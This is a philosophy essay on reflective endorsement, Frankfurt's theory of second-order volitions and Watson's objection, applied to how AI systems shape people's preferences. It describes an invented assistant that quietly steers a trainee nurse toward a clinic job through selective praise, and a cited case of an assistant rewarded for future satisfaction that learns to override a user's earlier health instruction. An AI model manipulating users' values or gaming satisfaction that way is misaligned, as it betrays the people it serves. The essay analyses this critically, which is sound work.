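# Reflective endorsement as a test of influences on a person's values: Frankfurt, Moran and AI-shaped preferences

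## What does it mean to judge an influence by endorsement?

Reflective endorsement is a person's acceptance of a desire, a value or an influence after she has considered it. Parents, friends, advertisers and now AI systems all affect what a person wants. Much of this influence is harmless or welcome, but some of it looks like interference, and philosophers use reflective endorsement as a test to distinguish them. In the simplest version of the test, an influence is acceptable if the person accepts its result when she thinks it over. The test draws on two theories. Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own when she wants it to be the one that moves her to act, which he called a second-order volition. Richard Moran held that people can speak for their desires, and not merely report them, through avowal, which means saying what one wants by considering what is worth wanting.

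*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, applies the test to AI. The study counts a user's changed value as genuine learning if she has reflected on it and feels that it represents her.

### An invented case

Ines, an invented character, is a trainee nurse who hopes to work in a hospice. Her grandmother died in one, and Ines remembers how the nurses there worked. At the start of her second year, she installs two apps on her phone: a video app, whose algorithm recommends whatever it predicts she will watch, and a chat assistant for help with pharmacology. She has not noticed that the assistant praises every sign of interest in better-paid work, or that its replies are polite and short when she mentions a hospice placement but warm and full of suggestions when she mentions a friend's salary at a private clinic.

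A year later she watches two hours of video a night and wishes she did not want to. She also wants a job in a cosmetic clinic, and she is content to want it. She says the work is skilled, the hours are regular, and she is tired of worrying about rent. She endorses her desire for the job, though the assistant helped to produce it, but not her desire to watch the videos.

Ines's case requires no exotic technology. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that were still present after 14 days, and her case spans a year.

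If we apply the test in its simplest form, the feed fails and the assistant passes. Many people will feel that this is too lenient on the assistant, and the hardest question for the test is whether endorsement counts when the influence itself produced it. But the simple form also doesn't distinguish between several things that Ines might be endorsing, and we need a few definitions to separate them.

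### Desires, preferences and values

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, but they can identify one by its usual effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge for one if she cannot, find the thought of tea pleasant, keep returning to it, and judge that tea seems like a good idea. Ines's desire for the clinic job has all of these effects, and so does her desire for the videos, except that she does not judge that watching them seems like a good idea.

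*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that psychologists treat a desire as directed at a single object and a preference as a relation between alternatives. The paper's own definition of a preference is much wider and includes any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about liking or disliking. The comparative sense is useful for describing Ines's case because she may still desire hospice work. To change her preference, the assistant only needed to strengthen a competing desire, not remove this one.

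A person's values are the things she holds to be worth wanting, doing or being, and she uses them to judge her desires. Andrews Reath, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), gives the example of someone who cares greatly about material goods, who can ask whether it is good to care so much and can change if she decides it is not. Ines wants the videos but doesn't value them. Her wish to work with the dying was a value as well as a desire, because she used to judge other plans by it.

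A first-order desire is a desire for something other than one's own desires, such as to watch a video or to change jobs. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire, such as Ines's wish that she did not want the videos. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call liking what one wishes one did not like a "guilty pleasure". They call liking something and being glad to like it a "righteous pleasure", which is how Ines feels about the clinic job. They add that people do not always want to be rid of a guilty pleasure in future. Ines does, so her case is fairly clear.

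### Why an outside cause is not the fault

Both the clinic job and the hospice were ideas that came to Ines from outside. The assistant suggested the clinic job. The idea of the hospice came from her grandmother's illness, the nurses who happened to be on duty, and parents who took her along to visit. Those causes had earlier causes, going back to a childhood in which she had no values yet with which to choose her first ones.

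More generally, if an outside cause were enough to make a value not a person's own, nobody would have any values of their own. Reath rejects the idea that autonomy, or self-government, means creating one's desires and values from nothing, because then no one would be autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) likewise starts from the observation that everything people do responds to circumstances they do not control, yet only some influences undermine their authority over their own actions. The difficulty is identifying those influences.

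Incompatibilists about autonomy resist this test. They hold that a person does not govern herself if causes beyond her control fully explain her motives, whether those causes are a hypnotist's commands or an ordinary upbringing. This may be right about free will, but it doesn't help distinguish the assistant's influence from the grandmother's, since on this view both are the same kind of cause. An incompatibilist who wanted to warn Ines about only one of them would need another reason.

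Ordinary life is full of influences that nobody would want to remove. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) points out that people choose schools, careers and partners on the recommendations of others, and argues that these recommendations help make them who they are. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to Ines's situation, a mother asks her confident son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. Her question is an outside influence that may well change what he wants, but it also helps him understand himself by giving him something relevant to think about. The assistant's praise encourages Ines in one direction and gives her very little to think about.

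If an influence on a person's values is objectionable, the fault must lie in how it works, what it produces, or how the person regards it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems affect preferences, accepts that preference change is natural and is concerned with large or fast shifts driven mainly by the system. That criterion limits how much and how fast a system may change preferences, whereas endorsement leaves the verdict to the person affected.

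Causes can still matter when we judge an influence by endorsement. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures on why morality binds people, discusses Bernard Mandeville's ironic claim that politicians invented virtue to keep their human cattle in line. Korsgaard argues that a person who believed this would lose her commitment to virtue. Such an origin does not prove that virtue is worthless, but someone who learned of it might stop endorsing virtue. Ines might also change her mind about the clinic if she read a year of the assistant's replies in one sitting, though she might not.

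### What she endorses, and when

Suppose someone asks Ines whether she endorses the assistant's influence. The question could be about the desire it left her with, the process that produced that desire, or her decision to use the assistant, and her answer may be different for each.

She endorses the desire for the clinic job but has no view about the process that produced it, because she does not know what it was. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, made the process central. He held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her, and that this identification must itself meet certain procedural constraints. *Exotic Journeys*, an online guide to philosophy, retells Dworkin's case of a skier who discovers that he wants to ski because he envies a brother who has always excelled at sports. Once he knows this, he can wish he were not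 motivated in this way or reaffirm the desire. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues call such attitudes "preference-change preferences", meaning preferences about how one's preferences are formed, and argue that a good result does not always excuse the way it came about.

A person can approve of a desire without approving of the process that produced it, and vice versa. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that a person might endorse a desire but not the means by which someone forced her into it. Conversely, a woman who believes in open argument may lose her religious faith to a good argument and miss it badly, but still have no complaint about how she lost it.

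Endorsing the decision to expose oneself to an influence is different from endorsing its effects. Ines chose to install the assistant and would choose it again for the pharmacology, but this is weak evidence that she accepts its effect on her career plans, because she wasn't choosing that effect. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system able to predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask the user before showing it. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content. Such consent can be informed even if the person doesn't know exactly how she will change. For example, a student who goes abroad hoping to come back changed endorses the exposure, and perhaps the process, without a definite result in mind.

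Whether a person endorses an influence can also depend on when they are asked. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, and it ends up supporting her unhealthy eating. Alice is then truly satisfied and endorses the influence, though her earlier self would have found the outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative.

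Ines's history follows the same pattern. Before she installed the assistant, she would have called the clinic a waste of her training. Now she calls it a sensible plan. If someone had asked her in the sixth month, she might have said that she was only looking. Her answer beforehand would have been free of the influence, but she didn't yet know what the change would be like. Her answer now is informed, but it comes from the person the influence has made. Asking her during the process has a practical advantage, because she can still examine the influence or stop it, although the values she answers with have already begun to change.

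The claim that a person "endorses" an influence could mean any of nine things, because there are three possible objects of endorsement and three possible times. For the clinic job, Ines's answer about the desire was no at the start and is yes now. Her answer about the exposure has been yes throughout, and nobody has yet asked her about the process. A survey that asked her only one of these questions could find that she endorses the influence or that she doesn't, depending on the question.

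### The rival tests

Tests other than endorsement give different results for Ines. If the test is actual choice, as in the economists' notion of revealed preference that Franklin and colleagues describe, her two hours a night show that she prefers the videos, and her regrets do not count. If the test is pleasure, what matters is how good each moment is for her as she lives it. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that maximises her evaluation of each moment, made at that moment, can do better by making her easier to satisfy. If the test is objective value, which Reath reports as one approach to autonomy, she must be able to correct her values by standards that do not depend on her opinion, so the worth of clinic work would matter more than her contentment with it. If the test is responsiveness to reasons, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, her motives or the processes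 behind them must respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against. We would then want to know whether she would drop the plan if she learned that most nurses in such clinics leave within a year.

The main advantage of endorsement over these alternatives is that it gives grounds for criticizing the feed without letting anyone else decide how Ines should live. Choice alone gives no such grounds, and a test of objective value lets others decide for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern theories of autonomy to this concern with protecting a person's decisions from paternalistic interference when they are rooted in the person's own values and commitments, even where others would have decided differently. The drawback is that an influence can pass the endorsement test alone even if the person endorses something foolish, or endorses it for poor reasons. Responsiveness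 to reasons is the closest rival, and the two may overlap a good deal, because someone who reflects on a desire will normally consider reasons for it.

### Where the phrase comes from

Before anyone applied the phrase "reflective endorsement" to video feeds, Korsgaard used it for a view about morality as a whole. In the 1992 lectures, Korsgaard asks what justifies the claims that morality makes on people, and sorts modern philosophers' answers into four kinds. Voluntarists appeal to the command of a legitimate authority, realists to moral facts, and Kantians to the agent's own will. Those who hold the fourth view, which Korsgaard calls "Reflective Endorsement", place the source of morality in human nature and then ask whether people, all things considered, have reason to accept the demands of their moral nature. Korsgaard kept the phrase as a chapter title, *Reflective endorsement* (1996),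 when the lectures became a book.

David Hume is the main historical example. In Korsgaard's reading, Hume thinks that a mental faculty has authority if we approve of it when we use it to examine its own workings. The understanding fails this test because the more we reason about whether reasoning leads to truth, the less confident we become. The moral sense passes because, when we use it to judge the sympathy it comes from, we approve of that sympathy. Bernard Williams, the modern example, asks whether living by a given set of values lets human beings flourish.

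Both apply the test to a whole moral outlook. Korsgaard applies it to single motives, using the example of a lawyer whose client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves the money to a worthless nephew, and she could secretly suppress it. She disapproves of doing so, but she has read Hume and knows that she disapproves of injustice because unjust acts *generally* do harm, whereas this one would do good. Her approval of her moral sentiments as a whole therefore does not tell her whether to act on this particular sentiment, so she has to ask again whether she endorses this motive. Korsgaard thinks this leads to Kant's view, in which agents test each impulse as it arises by asking whether they could will the principle of acting on it as a law.

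The same step applies to Ines. She may be glad that she is open to advice and still need to ask about the desire it left her with. Korsgaard's standard is also stricter than the blunt test's, because endorsing a desire means deciding that it is a reason to act, not just being content to have it. Korsgaard notes in a footnote how close this account is to that of Frankfurt, whose theory starts from the desire itself and what the person wants to do about it.

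## When is a desire a person's own, according to Frankfurt?

Frankfurt set out this theory in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). He begins by objecting to the philosopher Peter Strawson's use of the word "person" for anything that has both a body and states of consciousness, since many animals have both but are not persons in the normal sense. Frankfurt wants the word to mean a being with the attributes we find most important, and most problematic, in our own lives. A member of another species could in principle be a person in this sense, and some human beings might not be. Frankfurt thinks the structure of their will is what distinguishes persons, so he first explains what a will is.

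### The will as the effective desire

Saying that someone wants something conveys very little. Frankfurt points out that a man may want to do something yet feel nothing at the prospect, not know that he wants it, want something else far more, or even prefer death to doing it. Ines might want to revise, ring her mother and go to bed, and then spend the evening watching videos. All of these desires are hers, but only the desire to watch videos explains what she does.

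Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person to act, or that would move her if she acted. He calls it an effective desire because it takes her all the way to action, whereas other desires only incline her. A will in this sense is different from an intention. If Ines firmly intends to be asleep by eleven and is still watching at one, her will at one o'clock is the desire to watch. It is also different from willpower. An addict's craving is his will whenever he gives in to it, however much he hates it. Frankfurt does, however, use the word in its ordinary sense when he writes that such a craving moves the addict "against his will".

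### Wanting to have a desire and wanting to act on it

Someone who wants to have a desire may or may not want to act on it. Frankfurt gives the example of a physician who treats narcotics addicts and believes he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He therefore wants to have a real inclination to take it, not just the sensations that go with a craving. But he does not want to take the drug, and may feel no conflict about this, so giving it to him now might not satisfy any desire he has. Frankfurt adds that the physician might sensibly make sure beforehand that he could not satisfy the craving if it came.

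A man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. Merely having this desire isn't enough for him, because he wants it to be his will. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire of this kind a second-order volition. The physician, by contrast, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition in favor of taking the drug.

The physician can want the craving before he has it, but the man at his desk must already want to concentrate, because he could not coherently want that desire to move him if he did not have it. In a footnote, Frankfurt mentions a possible exception, someone who admires another person so much that he wants to have the same will without knowing what that will is.

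### Persons and wantons

Frankfurt considers second-order volitions, not second-order desires in general, essential to being a person. He calls a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. He draws this line partly for convenience. He concedes that a creature with second-order desires but no second-order volitions would differ significantly from a brute animal, and that for some purposes it would be better to call it a person.

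A wanton, in Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. He may still deliberate carefully about how to get what he wants, and he may put off one pleasure for the sake of another. Frankfurt's wantons include all non-human animals that have desires, all very young children and perhaps some adults. Other adults act wantonly some of the time.

Second-order volitions matter so much to Frankfurt because they give a person a stake in conflicts between her desires. When a wanton's desires conflict, the stronger one prevails, and he neither wins nor loses. A person who has formed a second-order volition has taken a side. Frankfurt says she makes one of the desires "more truly" her own and withdraws from the other, which is what he means by identification. Both desires are still hers in the literal sense that she has them, but if the one she has withdrawn from moves her anyway,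 she can say that a force other than her own made her act.

Frankfurt's 1971 account of when a desire is a person's own requires less reflection than one might expect. A person needs reason to become critically aware of her will, but her second-order volitions need not express a moral view, and Frankfurt allows that she may form them capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. She also need not struggle to satisfy them, since some people want to be kind and are kind without effort.

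### Three addicts

Frankfurt illustrates the account with three narcotics addicts. They have the same physiological condition, and in each of them the craving is irresistible.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain be the one that moves him. He tries everything he can think of, but he always fails to overcome the craving. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, perhaps because of conditioning, but he has never considered which of them should move him and has no preference. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. He wants the desire for the drug to move him, and if it began to fade, he would take steps to revive it.

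An observer who recorded only when each man took the drug could not tell them apart. To explain how they differ in freedom and responsibility, Frankfurt needs to distinguish two kinds of freedom.

### Freedom of action and freedom of the will

Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants. An animal that can run in any direction it likes has this freedom, but we don't suppose that it has free will. A person can also lose freedom of action without her will becoming less free, provided she doesn't know about the loss. *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988) cites a well-known case in which a man decides to stay in a room without realizing that he is locked in. He isn't free to leave, but his will may be as free as it was before the door was locked.

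Freedom of the will is the freedom to have the will one wants. The 1988 paper, whose wording of the conditions benefited from Frankfurt's own suggestions, breaks this into three requirements:

1. The person has second-order volitions.
2. The desires that move her to act do not conflict with those volitions.
3. Those desires move her because of her second-order volitions, so that if she had wanted a different will she would have had one.

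The wanton fails the first requirement, and the unwilling addict fails the second. The willing addict meets both but fails the third, because the craving would move him even if he came to detest it. Scanlon calls it a coincidence that the addict acts on the desire he wants to act on. *Frankfurt's Theory*, an online summary of the paper, states the third requirement mathematically: a person's effective desires must be at least partly a function of her second-order volitions.

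According to Frankfurt, moral responsibility depends on something weaker than having a free will. A person acts freely, and "of his own free will", if he does what he wants to do because he wants to do it, and if the desire that moves him is his will because it is the will he wanted. The willing addict meets these conditions even though his will is not free. Frankfurt is inclined to say that the addict's craving is effective twice over, once because of the addiction and once because he wants it to be. He could not have had a different will, but he would not have wanted one, so he may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

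| | Unwilling addict | Wanton addict | Willing addict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order desires | To take the drug, and to refrain | To take the drug, and perhaps to refrain | To take the drug |
| Second-order volition | That the desire to refrain should move him | None | That the desire for the drug should move him |
| What moves him | The craving, despite his volition | The craving, as the stronger desire | The craving, through both the addiction and his volition |
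| Does he act freely? | No | Frankfurt does not say | Yes |
| Does he have a free will? | No | No | No |
| Is he responsible? | No, by implication | Frankfurt does not say | He may be |

Frankfurt never says outright that the unwilling addict is not responsible, but it follows from his claims that responsibility requires acting freely and that this addict does not take the drug of his own free will. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, reads him this way and defends the verdict. Sripada also explains that the pair of cases is useful because neither man can control what he does. A theory that bases responsibility on control therefore has to treat them alike, while a theory that bases it on whether an action expresses the agent's self can excuse the unwilling addict and blame the willing one.

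But *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* describes a university teacher who wants to leave a room to teach a class but is superstitious, and a black cat is asleep above the door. He struggles with his fear, gives in and stays. His will isn't free in Frankfurt's sense, because he acts on a fear he would rather not act on. Yet the paper observes that most of us would blame him for missing the class, and concludes that he acted freely.

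The teacher's desires seem to have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, yet we blame only the teacher. One possible explanation is that we assume the teacher could have walked past the cat if he had tried harder, whereas Frankfurt stipulates that the addict's craving is irresistible. If so, the addict's excuse depends partly on his lack of control, not only on the mismatch between his will and his second-order volition. That would be a problem for a theory of responsibility based on self-expression alone. It would be less of a problem for the claim about ownership, since both men can still say they acted on a desire they had disowned.

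### Why anyone would want a free will

Frankfurt thinks a theory of free will should explain why we want free will and why we do not ascribe it to animals. On his theory, we want it because having it satisfies our higher-order desires, while a person without it finds herself estranged from what she does, like a bystander. We do not ascribe it to animals because they have no higher-order volitions to satisfy. Speaks (2009), in *Frankfurt's compatibilist theory of free will*, adds that the theory explains freedom in terms of desire, a relatively unmysterious notion.

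Frankfurt contrasts this with Roderick Chisholm's theory that a free action begins with an event in the brain caused by the agent and not by any other event. Frankfurt objects that the theory gives no reason to think a rabbit moving its leg is less likely to cause such an event than a person moving a hand. He also questions why anyone should care about having this power, since a person who had it might notice no difference in her experience.

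In his 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) defined a free will more simply, as agreement between the desire that governs a person's action and her higher-order volition. This definition no longer requires the volition to produce the agreement, so the willing addict would seem to have a free will after all.

### Small children

It is hard to accept that all very young children are wantons. Suppose a three-year-old refuses to go out and play because her dog is sick and she wants to sit with it. She has no opinion about which of her desires should move her, yet her wish to stay with the dog seems to be her own, perhaps more so than her tantrum that morning over a broken biscuit.

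*Caring and Internality* objects that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things, so caring cannot depend on the capacity to reflect on one's motives. The paper argues that internality cannot depend on this capacity either. Internality is the property a desire has when it is truly the person's own rather than just something that occurs in her.

In the 2004 lectures, Frankfurt still describes children, together with animals, as "wantonly unreflective", and says that they follow their most insistent impulse without any interest in what sort of creature this makes them. But he required very little reflection. A higher-order response need not be thoughtful or even fully overt, and people may become responsible "on the run" without being entirely aware of it. This could include a five-year-old who is ashamed of having wanted to hit her brother. It doesn't cover the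 girl and her dog, because she is thinking about the dog and isn't responding to her own desire in any way.

The example of the child seems to show that a desire can be someone's own without a second-order volition. This objection does not refute the other half of Frankfurt's account, because the unwilling addict's opposition to his craving is still a good reason to say that the craving is not fully his.

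### From addicts to influences

Frankfurt was writing about the will, but we can turn his account into a test of influences such as apps and advertisers. An influence fails if it leads a person to act on a desire that they do not want to act on. To apply the test to Ines, we need to know which desire moves her to act, whether the influence caused it to move her, and which desire she wants to act on.

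The video feed fairly clearly fails the test. Ines's desire to watch moves her for two hours a night, and the feed keeps that desire effective by offering whatever she is most likely to watch next. She wishes she did not have the desire, and we can suppose that at midnight she would much rather act on her desire to sleep. She could probably put the phone down if she tried harder, which makes her more like the teacher with the cat than the unwilling addict, and she may deserve some of the blame for her late nights. But the feed has still helped to give her a will she does not want.

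Brown applies the same reasoning to recommender systems in general, arguing that addiction to the thrill of seeing a post go viral impairs the ability to act on second-order desires, just as addiction to nicotine does. Brown also argues that recommender systems cause this kind of mismatch by design, because they rely on people's behavior, which is a poor guide to their second-order desires. In Frankfurt's terms, Ines's viewing history records her will but not her second-order volitions, so a contented viewer with the same habits would leave the same record. Ashton and Franklin conclude that recommender systems should learn what users prefer their preferences to be.

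The test may be too narrow, because it does not rule out an influence that gives someone an unwelcome desire she never acts on. If an advertisement left Ines with an unwanted craving for a cigarette but she never smoked one, the advertisement would pass the test because it had not affected her will, although she could reasonably resent it. A broader test could rule out any influence that gives her a desire she wishes she did not have, but it would then rest on second-order desires in general rather than on volitions.

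Frankfurt's test is also hard to apply to people who have no volition about the desire in question. Imagine a friend of Ines's who watches the same videos for the same two hours and has never asked himself whether he wants to be someone who does this. He neither wants the desire to move him to act nor wants it not to. If an influence fails whenever the person lacks a volition in favour of the desire, every influence on a wanton fails, including his mother's reminders to eat. If it fails only when the person has a volition against the desire, no influence on a wanton can fail. The sensible course is to give no verdict until he has considered the matter. That is acceptable for the friend, whom we can ask, but worse for the three-year-old, because an influence could draw her away from the things she cares about and we could never detect this with Frankfurt's test.

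Ines does have a view about the clinic job. Nobody has hired her yet, but a person's will includes the desires that would move her when she acts, and her desire for this job would decide where she applies. She is content to let it. She is far less enthusiastic than the willing addict, but Frankfurt says in the later lectures that even weary resignation can amount to accepting a desire as one's own. The assistant helped to produce the desire, but its influence passes Frankfurt's test because the test depends only on how her desires now relate to one another.

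If she applies to the clinic, then, she acts freely. Whether her will is free by the 1971 definition is harder to say, because that depends on what would happen if she changed her mind about the kind of nurse she wanted to be. Her desire for the clinic job might then stop moving her to apply, or the assistant's daily encouragement might keep her applying anyway. In the second case her will is not free, and she is content with it now only by luck, like the willing addict.

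## Why should a desire about a desire carry authority?

When Ines is watching videos at midnight, Frankfurt's test favors her wish to stop. But that wish is also a desire, and the only reason given so far for favoring it is that it concerns another desire. It isn't obvious why this should make it more her own. People have idle and borrowed desires about their desires, just as they do about other things.

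### Watson's objection

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) turned this doubt into the standard objection to Frankfurt. Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about her own second-order volitions, having them without caring which prevails.

Suppose Ines wishes she did not want the videos but also wishes to go on wanting them, because her friends talk about little else. Her second-order desires now conflict. A third-order desire could favor one of them, but her third-order desires might conflict too, and we could ask why she should care about either. Watson writes that to bring higher-order desires into a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". If each desire needs support from a higher one, the series never ends. She could stop at some level, but the choice of level would be arbitrary, since the last desire has no more support than the first one had.

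This objection raises the question of how the series of higher-order desires ends, and also of why the desire at the end should have any authority. Answering the first question might do nothing to answer the second, which arises even for a person with a single second-order desire and no conflict. In the introduction to the anthology *Free Will*, Watson describes the problem of authority as a mistake about the order of explanation. Frankfurt wanted to explain identification through higher-order desires, but a higher-order desire has authority only if the person already identifies with it.

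### Values in place of higher desires

Watson bases his own view on a distinction between wanting something and valuing it. In one of his examples, a woman has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. In another, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees anything good in acting on the urge. It doesn't count as a reason for them at all, so their other reasons don't need to outweigh it.

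On this view, a person's values are the principles and ends she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. Together with her beliefs about the facts, they lead her to judgments about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls these values her valuational system, and calls whatever moves her to act her motivational system. She acts unfreely when her motivational system leads her to do something she does not judge worth doing.

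Higher-order desires then become by-products of judgments about what is worth doing. If Ines judges that sleep is better than another hour of videos, her reasons for sleeping are also reasons to want her desire for sleep to prevail. Watson thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not by surveying the desires they already have, and that they often come to value things they had not wanted before. This fits how Ines came to want hospice work, which she admired in other people before it occurred to her to do it herself.

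Values also seem to end the series of higher-order desires without an arbitrary stop. A person can reject any one of her values, but only on the basis of other values, so she cannot coherently step back from all of them at once. That gives authority to her values as a whole, though it doesn't show that any particular one is secure.

Watson recognizes that a person's values can be hard to identify. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may call it wicked and feel guilty about considering it, yet see no justification for staying married. Her aversion is a habit she expresses in moral language. A strong desire can also affect a person's judgment, so that the thing looks worthwhile only while she wants it. We can detect this by comparing what she says at the time with what she says before and after. This works well for a man who has been drinking, and for Ines at one in the morning, but much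 less well for an influence that has lasted a year and isn't over.

Another problem is that people sometimes stand fully behind actions they do not think best. Suppose Ines goes dancing the night before an exam. She knows she ought to revise, but she would hate to be the sort of person who stayed in. Watson later acknowledged that someone may act freely on a desire to do something merely because it is fun or thrilling. If the desire to dance is Ines's own, then values alone don't determine which desires are hers, and Frankfurt had some reason to keep looking for the answer in the will.

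### Decisive commitment and the checked sum

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, when he wrote that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders. He also claimed that a person can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. In his view, her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question about it.

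Watson replies that this doesn't help if a decisive commitment is just a refusal to go any further. He adds that if commitment is what matters, a person could commit herself directly to a course of action. Ines could commit herself to going to bed, and higher-order desires would be unnecessary.

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt admitted that his earlier wording was "terribly obscure" and tried to explain it with a comparison, which Peeters (2016) sets out in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total could keep checking forever, but if she has no reason to expect a different total, stopping is sensible and not arbitrary. A person who reflects on her desires can likewise stop when she finds no conflict and expects none, and by deciding in favor of a desire at that point, she makes it fully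 her own.

The comparison with checking a sum explains well how reflection can end, but it explains authority less well. A sum has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it, and repeated checks are evidence of that total. If Ines reconsiders her wish to stop watching and gets the same result every time, we still need to know what she is getting right. She may be confirming that sleep is better for her than videos, but then her judgment about what is worth doing has the authority, as Watson said. Or she may be finding the same wish in herself each time, which shows only that the wish is stable, as a craving can also be.

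Holton (2009), in *Identification*, a handout for a philosophy course at MIT, points out that Frankfurt runs two situations together. Checking a sum is a matter of deciding that no more checking is needed. A person torn between two desires has to embrace one and make the other what Frankfurt calls an "outlaw", and it isn't clear that she must also expect to confirm this decision forever. Holton also doubts that such decisions make a person consistent. Imagine that Ines decides for the clinic over the hospice because of the pay, for the hospice over a hospital ward because of the patients, and for the ward over the clinic because of the training. Each decision may be perfectly firm, but together they go round in a circle. If she drops the loser of each comparison for good, the result depends on where she starts:

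| Comparison she makes first | What she drops | Remaining comparison | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic and hospice | Hospice | Ward and clinic | Ward |
| Hospice and ward | Ward | Clinic and hospice | Clinic |
| Ward and clinic | Clinic | Hospice and ward | Hospice |

It would be odd to call the job she ends up with the one she really wanted, when a different first question would have led her to another job.

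### Satisfaction

Frankfurt changed his approach again in "The Faintest Passion" (1992). He now held that to identify with a desire is to be satisfied with it, and he defined satisfaction as a state of the whole mind in which there is no tendency or inclination to change its condition. As Peeters explains, a person can be satisfied in this sense without believing that her desire is good, approving of it, intending to keep it, or doing anything else.

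Frankfurt avoids the regress by defining satisfaction as an absence of restlessness. If satisfaction were an attitude, we could ask whether the person was satisfied with that attitude, and then with the next one. An absence needs no further attitude behind it, so the regress ends when reflection leaves a person with no wish to change.

Peeters objects that someone may have no wish to change, and so be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, because she is depressed, bored or lazy. Suppose that Ines has a bad winter, gives up on her early nights, and stops minding the videos. She has no inclination to change anything about herself, so by Frankfurt's definition she identifies with her desire to watch. Frankfurt did say that this lack of inclination must not be "wantonly unselfconscious", which would exclude a person who had never examined her own motives. But Ines would still meet the definition, because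 she has examined her motives and understands them quite well, even though she no longer has the energy to object.

*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a reappraisal of this stage of Frankfurt's work, argues that critics who complain that his account lacks normative foundations often miss his aim, which was to understand how people avoid being passive in what they care about. That is a fair point against critics who expected him to say which desires are good. But it makes the bad winter example more awkward for him, because a depressed person's contentment with her desires is about as passive as an attitude can be.

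### Caring, love and necessity

In his work on caring, Frankfurt describes a more active attitude. He says that to care about something is to want to go on wanting it. A person who cares treats neglecting the desire as a lapse, and she takes steps to refresh it if it begins to fade. The 2004 lectures describe, by contrast, a person with an idle inclination to flick away a crumb, who is quite willing to be moved by it. Her will is free, but she doesn't care about the crumb, and she wouldn't mind if the inclination vanished.

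This gives second-order desires a clearer role. Jech (2009), in *Wholehearted Love*, observes that Frankfurt never properly explained what a second-order desire does. Someone who wants tea normally tries to get some, but it is hard to see what trying to get a desire would involve beyond wanting to have it. Caring partly answers this, since a person can protect a desire she already has. A nurse who cares about her work but feels her interest fading might ask to move to a new ward.

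It also gives us a stricter question to ask about the clinic job. Ines is content to want the job, but if she lost her phone for a month and the desire faded, would she try to revive it? The willing addict in Frankfurt's 1971 paper would try to revive his craving. Ines might not, and we could then conclude that she had accepted the desire without ever caring about the job.

Frankfurt thinks that some caring is beyond a person's control. People cannot begin or stop loving by deciding to, and he denies that love has to be a response to the value of what they love. Parents see their children as valuable because they love them. In his view, love creates reasons and does not depend on any. In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, an essay from the 1990s, Frankfurt describes "necessities of love", which he sets beside the necessities of prudence and duty. A person moved by any of these necessities acts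 voluntarily but has no real alternative. Frankfurt calls the general phenomenon volitional necessity. In his well-known example, a mother decides that it would be best to give up her child, but when the time comes she finds that she cannot bring herself to do it.

If some caring is necessary in this way, reflection can stop at a point nobody chose, so the stopping point can hardly be an arbitrary choice. In the lectures, Frankfurt also argues that reflection can stop only at caring. A thing is important only if it makes a difference and that difference is itself important, so a search for things that are important in themselves would never end. He concludes that importance must rest on a fact about what the person already cares about. This regress is much like the one Watson used against him, and Frankfurt ends it in a similar way, since both hold that a person cannot assess her commitments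 from a position where she has none.

Neither the mother's love nor the addict's craving can be given up at will, however, and only the love is supposed to have authority. Frankfurt's explanation is that the mother's inability comes from her own will. She can't give up the child partly because she is unwilling to become someone who could, while the addict would gladly lose his craving. This is a real difference, but it lies in how each of them regards the motive, and Watson had asked why a person's attitude to her motives should carry authority. Frankfurt can reply that the mother has no further attitude from which she could challenge this one. There may be no better answer, but it only describes what a particular person is unable to challenge, and people could easily challenge many of their second-order desires, including Ines's wish to stop watching videos.

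Frankfurt argued that without such limits our decisions would be arbitrary and our wills too empty to be autonomous. Some philosophers doubt this. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* defends the view that people can be autonomous in what they care about while remaining free to care about something else.

### Acceptance without approval

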